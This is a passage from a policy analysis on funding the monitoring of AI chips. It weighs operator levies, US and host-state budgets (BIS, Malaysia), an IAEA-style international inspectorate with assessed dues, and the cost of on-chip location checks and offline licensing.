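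Both companies won in September 2025, on a narrower point. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) and a parallel ruling for Meta, the EU's General Court held that the Commission's method for counting users was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and member states can block. The Commission had instead put the method, which used data from outside companies, in its decisions addressed to each platform. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay, according to *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the rulings from the Court of Justice of the European Union. They kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the rulings became final, so that the Commission could redo them. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the Commission could do this in a new delegated act or by amending the existing fee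 regulation.

The equivalent weak point in an AI levy would be the method for counting chips. A company with a million chips could save a lot by disputing whether older chips count, or how many H100s a new one equals. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by writing the method into the law. Total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules already define, would be a reasonable basis.

### Small operators and customers who leave

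Fixed costs are the main problem for small operators. If compliance takes one full-time employee at $200,000 a year, a cloud company with 100,000 chips would pay $2 per chip each year. One with 1,000 chips would pay $200 per chip, which is 0.6% of the H100's launch price and 20 times the $10 levy in the earlier example. A levy would therefore burden small companies much less than a duty that costs every operator about the same, and replacing some duties with a levy would shift costs toward the largest firms.

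Governments can also exempt small operators or charge them less. The NRC reduces its yearly fees for small businesses, and the EU charges only the largest platforms. The remote-access rule's threshold has a similar effect, since a company with fewer than about 760 H100s could exceed it only if its sites were linked to someone else's.

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected cloud companies. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but could easily run copies of a finished model. BIS's practice of adding linked sites together deals with training better than with running finished models.

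Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would limit unmonitored chips to 16 H100-equivalents. BIS's threshold is nearly 50 times higher, so many more small owners would have to pay under the agreement. The best solution is probably to make fees rise steeply with the owner's size and let small owners share a monitored building, so that one set of inspectors and equipment serves all of them.

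Customers might also move to suppliers that nobody monitors. A levy of a tenth of a cent an hour would persuade hardly anyone to do so, but disclosure might, because a company developing a secret product may not want its cloud provider describing its work to the US government twice a year. Its alternatives are limited for now, because the remote-access rule applies to American chips wherever they are and whoever holds them, and Huawei's share of the market is small. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chips.

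The current rules may push customers toward American clouds. The new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries does not apply to companies headquartered in the US, provided the exporter files reports. A local cloud company in Kuala Lumpur therefore faces delays that an American competitor in the same city can avoid. A fee based on chip count would not fix this, because the disadvantage depends on where a company is headquartered.

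Operators may also pass fees on to their customers, which is part of the aim for anyone who thinks compute buyers should pay. Companies that use their own chips would pay directly.

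## The case for paying from national budgets

If monitoring keeps smuggled chips away from a hostile army, everyone that army might threaten is safer, including people who have never bought compute. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can withhold it from those who refuse to pay, and protecting one person does not reduce anyone else's protection. Companies left to themselves would buy too little of it, since each does better by waiting for the others to pay, which is also why governments fund armies from taxes.

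Because monitoring is a public good, governments have to make sure it happens, but it does not follow that taxpayers should pay for it. Reactor safety is also a public good, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still bills the industry for nearly all its work. A better argument for public funding is that it keeps inspectors independent. An auditor hired by a data center operator can lose the contract by reporting too many problems, while a government inspector's job does not depend on the findings. But a compulsory fee gives much of the same protection, because the operator cannot withhold it, so this argument counts mainly against audits that operators commission themselves.

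Governments also want to control who enters sensitive data centers, such as those that handle government work. Officials would rather admit inspectors they have vetted than a contractor working for a foreign chip company. That gives the host state a reason to pay for inspections on its territory, even when another country made the rules.

### What the exporting state would pay

The official price of the Chip Security Act is in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office, usually called CBO, estimates for Congress what bills would cost. On May 1, 2026, it published figures for the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in March. It expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees:

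10 employees × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year

This comes to $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031, with the first year costing less. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, so it is not guaranteed.

The ten employees would write the regulations, process license applications, look for exporters who lack a license, and prepare reports to Congress. CBO does not mention visits to data centers or investigations of chips that stop responding to pings. It also expects very few additional people to face penalties, which is surprising if several hundred thousand smuggled chips are in China and the act is meant to help find them.

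The $240,000 covers only compensation. BIS's enforcement unit has a budget of $122 million and 299 positions this year, or about $408,000 per position including travel, offices and computers. At that rate, the ten employees would cost $4.1 million a year. The estimate is therefore probably low, but even $4.1 million is a small sum.

The larger gap concerns companies' costs. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to report whether a bill would impose duties on private companies that cost more than a yearly threshold, which is $214 million in 2026. CBO found that the Chip Security Act imposes a duty on companies and that the cost of this duty is below the threshold. CBO did not estimate, however, that compliance will cost companies less than $214 million a year.

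The duty CBO counted is narrow. Companies that need no license, but are involved in making, selling or transferring advanced AI chips, would have to give the Commerce Department information on request. CBO expects them to have that information already. It did not count the security mechanisms themselves because exporters have no right to a license, so a new condition for getting or keeping one, such as location checks or audits, is not a mandate, however much it costs. The estimate therefore leaves out firmware, ping servers, downtime and lost sales.

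This reasoning may now apply to fewer exports. In May, a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips worldwide was still formally in place, although the Bureau of Industry and Security had never enforced it. The bureau rescinded the rule in November, and many friendly countries can again receive the chips without a license. If the act required security mechanisms for those exports too, the Congressional Budget Office might have to count the cost of the mechanisms as a mandate.

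### What BIS can do with its current budget

The ten new employees would join an agency whose budget is already growing quickly.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BIS | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Officers abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 2026 total is from the House Appropriations Committee, and the 2027 total is from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) gives the number of officers abroad in June 2025. The newer enforcement and staffing figures are from agency head Kessler's July testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He said that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that their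 unit should be "orders of magnitude larger."

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted to US embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks. If there were 12 such officers all year, each did an average of about 135, or more than two a week. The checks covered every kind of controlled export, not only AI chips.

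Inspection coverage is especially thin in China. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) describes a letter from ARI, an advocacy group, that cited reports that BIS had just two inspection officers for the whole country. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, against 1.79 million exports, or about one check per 10,000 exports. This ratio makes BIS look worse than it is, since most of those exports were presumably harmless.

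More worryingly, the auditors also found that of the 642 checks BIS opened on exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, 99 had stayed open for months or years, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. Managers did not know this until the auditors told them. The case-tracking software cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to look through the records one at a time. A larger budget would not fix this by itself. BIS also lacks a long-term plan for how many staff it needs, and last attempted one for the whole bureau in 2016, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO. Still, the audit supports using public inspectors, because an inspector general could read BIS's files and publish what was wrong, whereas nobody has similar access to the files of an auditor hired by an operator.

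The Chip Security Act would add to the backlog. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tells Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that location checks would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But if the act passes and BIS gets only the ten people in CBO's estimate, BIS may not have time to follow up on the leads, and much of what chipmakers and operators spend on monitoring could be wasted.

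### Whether fines could repay taxpayers

Export control enforcement already brings in more than it costs. David Peters, who runs the enforcement unit, told Congress in February that the unit had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. The total is over three times the unit's budget. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, also asked for higher maximum fines, which are currently limited to twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater.

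CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) likewise predicts that more enforcement funding would probably pay for itself. Smugglers in just three reported cases likely made about $140 million in profit, more than BIS's enforcement budget that year. Fines also avoid the unfairness of charging honest operators, because smugglers would pay them.

Fines would be a poor basis for a regular budget. BIS imposed about $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and in 2026 a single settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, was worth $252 million. An agency funded by fines would have had to lay off most of its staff in 2024. It would also have a reason to pursue large companies that can pay rather than shell companies that vanish. In practice, fines count as federal revenue, and the government can spend only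 part of the money without a new appropriation.

### A comparison with testing AI models

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made a more detailed estimate for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests AI models and develops standards, but has no role in tracking chips. IFP calculates that CAISI needs up to $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but has about $15 million.

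To get this figure, IFP listed CAISI's tasks and estimated how many staff each would need, after talking to organizations that test AI models and looking at comparable institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, for a total of about $350,000 per employee. The four main areas of work would cost $52 million. Leadership, support staff, contractors, computing and other overhead account for the remaining $32 million. A minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million that the administration has requested for 2027.

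IFP favors a bigger CAISI, but one of its comparisons is unconvincing. It points out that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does, but a model does not cost more to test when the government testing it is larger.

At IFP's rate of about $350,000 a year per expert, a hundred chip-monitoring specialists who could examine firmware, logs and seals would cost about $35 million a year, before any equipment. Some would cost more, since IFP thinks senior researchers need salaries above the normal federal ceiling. CAISI's finances also illustrate the risk of relying on tax money. It has less than a fifth of the funding IFP thinks it needs, and a third of what it has is a temporary loan from a federal technology fund.

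### What host states would pay for

A host state's bill would be smaller. Foreign inspectors need escorts, who confirm their identities and keep them out of rooms the visit does not cover. Somebody also has to keep a national record of which chips have arrived and who has them. A country that does not want foreign inspectors would need trained inspectors of its own.

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, is beginning to do some of this. It introduced its own controls on movements of American AI chips in 2025. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Anyone planning to build one would have to disclose who will operate it, where it will be and how many GPUs it will bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips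 use* (2026). A week later the government announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports. Customs and enforcement agencies will assist, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

But Malaysia lacks basic records. On December 1 Johari asked in parliament how Washington expected his officials to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips." The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) says he wants the names of Nvidia's customers so that Malaysia can track shipments in a public registry. He was asking for information rather than money, and the US government could supply some of it cheaply, since exporters now need a license for many of these shipments.

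Domestic inspectors would not be expensive either. Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects. If two inspectors spent a week at each of them twice a year, the work would take 468 inspector-weeks, or about ten full-time jobs. Even at the $240,000 that CBO allows for a BIS employee, they would cost $2.4 million a year. This rough estimate suggests that if a host state refused, it would mostly be for reasons other than the inspectors' pay.

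### Why a host might refuse, and why it might agree

One reason for a government to refuse to pay is that the benefit goes mainly to another country. A data center in Johor, the Malaysian state where many are being built, may have a foreign owner, American chips and foreign customers. Malaysian taxpayers would be paying to enforce an American policy. Strict inspections may also drive investors to neighboring countries that are less strict, and analysts warn that tighter scrutiny could slow the sector's growth (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).

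Sovereignty is another reason to pay from national budgets. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept American conditions on where US companies can send the chips they make there, but not conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing and producing chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold." He was talking about factories rather than inspections, but Malaysia could easily give the same answer to a request to inspect Chinese-owned data centers.

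However, the US can penalize countries that refuse, and import restrictions are not its only option. In its November rule, BIS threatens to give countries that tolerate evasion a lower status under US export rules. The rule also lets the Commerce Department extend the new chip license requirement to more countries. Johari said on November 18 that data-center operators should comply with the new American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). A few million dollars for inspectors would be a small expense compared with the investment Malaysia has to protect.

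The US has also offered access to chips in return for cooperation. Its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia let both countries invest in advanced American chips under what BIS calls "strong security conditions." Several other countries have agreed in trade deals to align with US export controls and coordinate on enforcement. A Gulf government might describe its agreement differently, but if these deals work as BIS says, host states accept some enforcement costs in exchange for chips or trade.

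### Unreliable budgets, free riders and trust

Legislatures can change an agency's funding every year. In March 2025 BIS faced a budget cut of more than 10%, by Senator Patty Murray's count. By June the administration was asking for $303 million for the next fiscal year, an increase of 59%. A Senate committee approved $211 million in July (Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025)), and Congress settled on $235 million the following January. In between, a 43-day government shutdown slowed the review of export licenses. An inspectorate would find it hard to train people or order equipment with such unpredictable funding, and smugglers could exploit gaps in inspection.

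Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an agency keep money from one year to the next. Of BIS's $235 million budget, $94 million (40%) remains available until spent, according to the Congressional Record (2026). That money would suit one-off purchases such as logging equipment. Salaries are harder to cover this way, because an agency that hires with money it may not get again may have to dismiss people later.

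Other countries benefit from American enforcement without contributing, but this free-rider problem has not stopped the US from paying. The sums are small for a government that considers the matter vital, and paying alone lets it choose what BIS investigates. The problem is more likely to deter host states from paying, since they get less of the benefit and have less say. The simplest remedy is for the exporting state to pay part of the host states' costs, or at least share its records with them.

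Trust is the hardest problem, because a government may be lenient with companies that bring it investment, or may lack the legal power to investigate them thoroughly. At his November 12 press conference, Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly helped Chinese users get Nvidia chips. He said he could not see which law applied if Speedmatrix had bought the GPUs for its own data centers. By December 1 Speedmatrix was on the American trade blacklist, and Malaysia had told its data-center operators not to do business with it. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under US export law extremely seriously. American officials would probably not have accepted a Malaysian finding that Speedmatrix had done nothing wrong, even if that were true.

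The US avoids this difficulty in export enforcement by sending its own officers and paying for them. An agreement with China could work the same way, with each government funding the inspectors it sends to the other's data centers. Each would trust its own team's findings, and neither could withhold money from the other's team. But each would also have to pay for escorts for the other's inspectors, and smaller countries without their own teams would have to rely on one side's account of what it found.

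## The case for an international budget

Under an international budget, member states pay assessed contributions into a common fund that employs the inspectors and buys their equipment. The main argument for it is that China and the United States would both find it harder to dismiss reports from an international inspectorate that neither pays for alone than reports from each other's national inspectors. If American inspectors reported that a Chinese company had carried out a forbidden training run, China could call the report politically motivated, and the United States could say the same of a Chinese report.

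The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the agency as a "vital role model," citing its discovery of Iran's undeclared enrichment plants and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Scher and colleagues point out that in both cases governments had given the agency intelligence. An independent inspectorate may therefore need tips from national spy agencies, but it can check them on site and reach a conclusion independent of the government making the accusation.

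A common budget also avoids duplication. Two rivals inspecting each other need two inspection arrangements, but ten countries all inspecting one another would need 90. Each inspecting country might want its own logging equipment, and each host would have to check every device for hidden spying functions before allowing it near the chips. A joint inspectorate could buy one design and let experts from all the members take it apart once. The IAEA already operates more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals for nuclear inspections.

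Finally, poorer states could take part. A country that cannot afford a single specialist in AI chips could still pay small dues and read the same findings as everyone else.

### What the proposals provide for

Under the superintelligence agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the US and China, would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions on a scale that the Council chooses. The draft gives no amount. The Council would adopt the budget by consensus, so either the US or China could block it. Other countries would owe nothing to the regular budget, but each would need a national agency to enforce the limits on AI research and would have to find and register the chips on its territory.

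Some of the largest expenses would fall outside that budget. The draft suggests that governments bring small clusters into monitored buildings by buying the chips from their owners or subsidizing the owners' electricity. At the draft's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $6.25 billion. National treasuries would presumably pay for these purchases, which could easily cost more than the inspections.

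In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, inspect data centers and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield does not propose a budget for it or say who would pay, and discusses cost-sharing only for a separate project, in which the US and its allies would develop advanced AI together. One model for that project is the F-35 fighter program, where an ally's tier reflects how much it pays and affects how much technology it receives. Such tiers may suit a weapons program, but an inspectorate that gave its biggest payers better information would lose the trust of the others.

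Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. The argument about trust between rivals would then mostly no longer apply, and China would not pay dues. If every other country joined and paid in proportion to its UN dues, the American share would rise from 22% to 27.5%. Members might also have to pay for years before routine inspections began, since the IAEA took 13 years to agree on its model inspection agreement.

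The best historical evidence comes from *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors did.

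One study of past treaties concludes that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, but it does not estimate the inspectorate's budget or say who should pay for it. The study's data only partly support this conclusion, since even multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors less than half the time. An agreement that began with just the US and China would also be bilateral, and countries in bilateral treaties almost always send their own inspectors.

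Some of the work could start without a treaty or dues. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as highly feasible. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining the agency's own database. Confidential inventories of the hardware in each data center would be more useful for tracking chips, but they rate low on feasibility because they require a central authority that can compel companies to report.

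### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA's safeguards program checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The program's regular budget has recently been somewhat over €150 million a year, and some governments add voluntary contributions. With this money the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, though inspecting a data center would involve quite different work.

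The organization preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty had a budget of $131 million in 2020. About 81% of it, or $106 million, went to verification, mainly a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer as an institutional model, spends very roughly €80 million a year. The test-ban organization, the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all rely mainly on assessed contributions, and member states have held the IAEA's budget to little or no real growth for most of the time since the mid-1980s.

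Together the three cost less than $400 million a year, or about 0.05% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. Governments have been willing to pay these amounts, but an AI inspectorate might need much more or less.

### Dividing $100 million among states

If an AI inspectorate needed $100 million a year, about what the test-ban organization spends on verification, countries could divide the bill using the UN scale, the most familiar method. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* sets the rates for 2025 to 2027. The scale starts from national income and gives discounts for heavy debt and low income per person, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% (Pew Research Center (2025)).

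The alternative is to charge each country for its share of the world's AI compute:

country's dues = $100 million × compute in the country ÷ compute in the world

The table's shares for the US (72%) and China (10%) come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The UN rates for Botswana and Burundi come from a United Nations list of members' payments. Botswana's data center is hypothetical, and its share assumes 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

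| | UN scale | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $22 million | $72 million |
| China | $20 million | $10 million |
| All other countries | $58 million | $18 million |
| Botswana, with no AI data center | $13,000 | $0 |
| Botswana, with a data center of 20,000 H100-equivalents | $13,000 | $125,000 |
| Burundi, with no AI data center | $1,000 | $0 |

Charging countries by their share of compute instead of by the UN scale would more than triple the American bill and halve the Chinese one. Most small states would pay nothing, but one that hosted a single large data center could owe about ten times as much as under the UN scale, even if an American company owned the chips. Billing the chip owner's home country instead would avoid this and shift even more of the cost to the US.

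Under the UN scale, poor or indebted countries pay less, and a ceiling limits the US share. The scale doesn't account for how much work a country creates for inspectors. The compute rule bases dues on that work, so countries would pay less if they had few chips or hid the ones they had. But the saving from hiding chips would be tiny, at $6.25 a year per H100-equivalent, and a government willing to hide them would have much stronger reasons for doing so.

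Measurement is a bigger problem. An older Epoch AI dataset, which counts the performance of known GPU clusters, put China's share at 15% of the world total in May 2025. With that figure, China would owe $15 million instead of $10 million. Smuggled chips, which may be about a third of China's compute, make this harder because China would have to declare them to pay its full dues, and under American law it should not have them.

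Income is easier to agree on than compute and changes more slowly. The UN revises its income-based scale every three years, though China's share still rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision (The Japan Times, 2024). A compute scale would need updating at least once a year. The proposed superintelligence agreement would supply the data, because it would require each country to update its chip register every 90 days.

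Under that agreement, only the US and China would pay at first. If they kept the ratio of their UN dues, the US would pay $52 million and China $48 million. If they paid in proportion to their compute, the US would pay $88 million and China $12 million. China would presumably prefer to split the budget by compute, and the US by UN dues. An even split seems the most likely compromise, since it is close to the UN ratio and neither country could claim to be the inspectorate's main funder.

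Another option is to have many countries pay but charge the most powerful ones extra. The United Nations does this for peacekeeping, where the five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 62% of the cost, compared with 52% of the regular budget. An AI agreement could add a surcharge for members of its Executive Council, who would have a veto.

### Late payment and frozen budgets

An AI inspectorate funded by dues would depend on governments to pay them, and the US has a long record of paying the UN late. Congress decides each year how much to provide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*, the account that covers dues to the UN and many other international organizations totaled $1.54 billion in 2024. American dues of $22 million for an AI inspectorate would be 1.4% of that. The US could easily afford this, but a dispute about the UN in general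 could delay payment.

If the US paid nothing for a year, the inspectorate would lose 22% of its income under the UN scale and 72% under the compute rule. Charging by compute may be fairer, but it would make the inspectorate much more dependent on the US Congress.

A reserve would help. The UN's $250 million working capital fund covers less than a month of its regular budget of about $3.5 billion. An AI inspectorate would need a larger reserve relative to its size, because a gap in monitoring could give someone time for a forbidden training run. A full year's budget would be a sensible target. The proposed superintelligence agreement requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and during that time inspectors must oversee the removal or disabling of its chips. This would be the inspectors' busiest period, and the departing country, one of their two funders, would have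 the least reason to keep paying them.

Penalties are harder to design. A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but on a council of two, suspending one country's vote would leave the other in control. Belfield's plan includes a better penalty for ordinary members, since only compliant countries could import advanced chips. An agreement could count unpaid dues as non-compliance. This would work on Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, but not on the US, which designs most of the chips.

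Monitoring budgets can also fail to keep up with the growth in AI chips. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that growth continued for three years while the budget stayed at $100 million, spending would fall from $5.85 per H100-equivalent to about 16 cents.

This exaggerates the problem, because inspectors visit sites and count chips, and the numbers of sites and chips grow more slowly than computing power. The superintelligence agreement would also ban the largest training runs and let its Council limit chip production, which should slow the growth. Still, a budget frozen for decades, as the IAEA's nearly was, would seriously handicap inspectors in an industry that changes this fast. The simplest remedy is to write a formula into the agreement that raises the budget with the number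 of registered chips and sites. Legislatures dislike such commitments, but they might accept one with a ceiling.

### Large payers and rich companies

A government that pays most of an inspectorate's budget can threaten to withhold the money. China would have good reason to distrust an inspectorate that got 72% of its money from Washington, so the compute rule undermines the main argument for an international budget.

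Under the superintelligence agreement, the large payers would gain less influence from their money because they would already have so much power. The US and China could each veto the technical body's decisions and block any challenge inspection, a visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. Countries outside the Council would pay nothing and have no vote, and some of them may not believe a finding that suits both powers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries have tended not to call for challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. They propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, which would limit large payers' influence however the members divided the costs.

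The UN scale has a different weakness. Countries other than the US and China would pay 58% of the budget but hold only about 18% of the compute, while five American companies own 71% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. Botswana, for example, would pay $13,000 toward checks on companies such as Microsoft. That is a small sum, and Botswana would benefit if the checks prevented a catastrophe, but the charge could still be unfair, and its finance minister might reasonably ask why Microsoft cannot pay it.

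Governments could recover their dues to the inspectorate from companies. If the US owed $72 million and collected it all from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the charge would equal 0.01% of their combined planned investment for 2026. The inspectorate would still receive its money from governments, so it would not have to pursue companies that refused to pay.

Companies could also pay the inspectorate directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes this for organizations that evaluate AI products. Developers would pay on a sliding scale into a fund, a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and no company could choose its evaluator. The same arrangement could work for data centers within one country. It is harder internationally because no world authority can compel a company to pay, so collection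 would still depend on national governments.

### Each side paying for its own inspectors

Two rivals could inspect each other without a common budget. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

If each side pays its own team, there are no dues to negotiate or collect, and each side decides for itself how much certainty is worth paying for.

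For AI, however, making each country pay for the inspections it carries out would divide the cost very unevenly. Suppose that inspecting 1% of the world's compute costs $1 million a year. China would pay $72 million to inspect data centers in the US, while the US would pay $10 million to inspect those in China. Under the compute rule, the US would pay the $72 million and China the $10 million. The real gap would probably be smaller, because inspectors can check a sample of chips and visiting a huge site may cost little more than visiting a medium-sized one.

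The two countries could instead agree on equal numbers of visits. Their costs would then be similar, but China would know less about American data centers than the US knew about Chinese ones. The superintelligence agreement limits challenge inspections in this way, to 20 a year in any one country. China might accept unequal coverage in return for American money or equipment, or it might insist on a common fund for routine monitoring.

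A data center in a third country such as Malaysia could receive one inspection team from the United States and another from China, each with its own equipment. A common inspectorate makes much more sense there than at the largest American and Chinese sites, where each rival will want to do its own inspections.

Scher and colleagues would combine international and national funding. Their international body would coordinate monitoring and keep the records, while the US and China also ran separate verification programs at their own expense. The body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. Running separate programs duplicates some work, but the common budget could be smaller than if the two countries relied on it alone, and both would still have their own sources of information if a payment to the body were late.

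## How much features built into chips cost

In 2024, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimated that a software-only location check would cost less than $1 million, including several years of operation. Features that change the chip more deeply take longer to develop and generally cost more, but most published figures for them are in months, person-years or chip area, not dollars.

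### What the $1 million covers

The only items that IAPS prices individually are the servers that time the chips' replies. Each would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, and several dozen at most would probably be enough. IAPS calls these calculations "extremely tentative." The R Street Institute's critique of location checks has a range of 39 to 500 servers. At the low end, three years would cost:

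- at the lower prices, 39 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $292,500
- at the higher prices, 39 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $877,500

With 500 servers, the same three years would cost $3.75–11.25 million, or at most $2.25 per chip if five million chips use the system.

The number of servers needed depends on how sure officials want to be of a chip's location. In an example from IAPS, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip in Tokyo must be within 933 kilometers of a server in Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from a chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so that chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers, including most of China, and officials would have to investigate. A stricter scheme would assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, in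 case someone has a faster link than fiber. The Tokyo chip could then be up to about 1,400 kilometers from Osaka, roughly the distance from Osaka to Shanghai, and the scheme would need a server closer to Tokyo to rule out China.

The itemized costs leave out staff. One employee at the $240,000 a year that the Congressional Budget Office allows for BIS staff would cost $720,000 over three years, nearly as much as 39 servers at the higher prices. The estimate also leaves out the chipmaker's work of writing and testing the firmware that responds to the servers. Transformer's figure of under $1 million for a firmware update may come from this estimate, in which case it mainly covers servers.

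Ansari repeated the $1 million figure in April 2026 without recalculating it. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify further work: extending the checks to millions of chips, protecting the servers from attack, and keeping slow networks from casting suspicion on honest owners. A precise check near the border of a restricted country might need satellites. Data centers would then have to install antennas, and the scheme would have to pay for satellite access. Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software shows that a chipmaker is willing to absorb the cost of a basic version, though not how large that cost was.

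### Using the hardware that chips already have

Existing chips can attest to their software as well as their location. Many recent processors can sign a record of the software they load, and an auditor with the developer's logs can use that record to check what the chips ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are building such systems to document how a developer trained a model.

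The cost of recording what a chip did is mostly in writing software, and Petrie and Aarne call this approach "relatively fast to deploy." But a record cannot stop the owner from running something else on the chip. In April 2026, Ansari also still described Nvidia's version as unable to handle work spread over several GPUs, and a large training run uses thousands.

A firmware update can go further and stop a chip from working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for offline licensing. A regulator signs a small license file that allows one specific chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, for example 10^15, which is about a week's work at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, records the license number so that nobody can use the same file twice, and counts down as it runs. At zero it stops until it receives another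 license. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra functions on a processor when the customer buys a license.

Petrie guesses that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the update could reach new chips and many old ones within a year. A team of ten working for six months would cost $1.75 million at $350,000 per person per year, the Institute for Progress's rate for technical staff in government. The team size and salary are assumptions, and chip engineers may well cost more.

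Licensing also has running costs, since somebody must review applications and issue the licenses. Renewing less often would save work, but a smuggled chip would then keep running for longer. A chip's memory may also limit how often its license can be renewed. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in the permanent memory best suited to recording used licenses. If each license took up one bit and a chip had 60 to spare, it could accept monthly licenses for five years, but weekly ones for only 14 months.

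### A separate security processor

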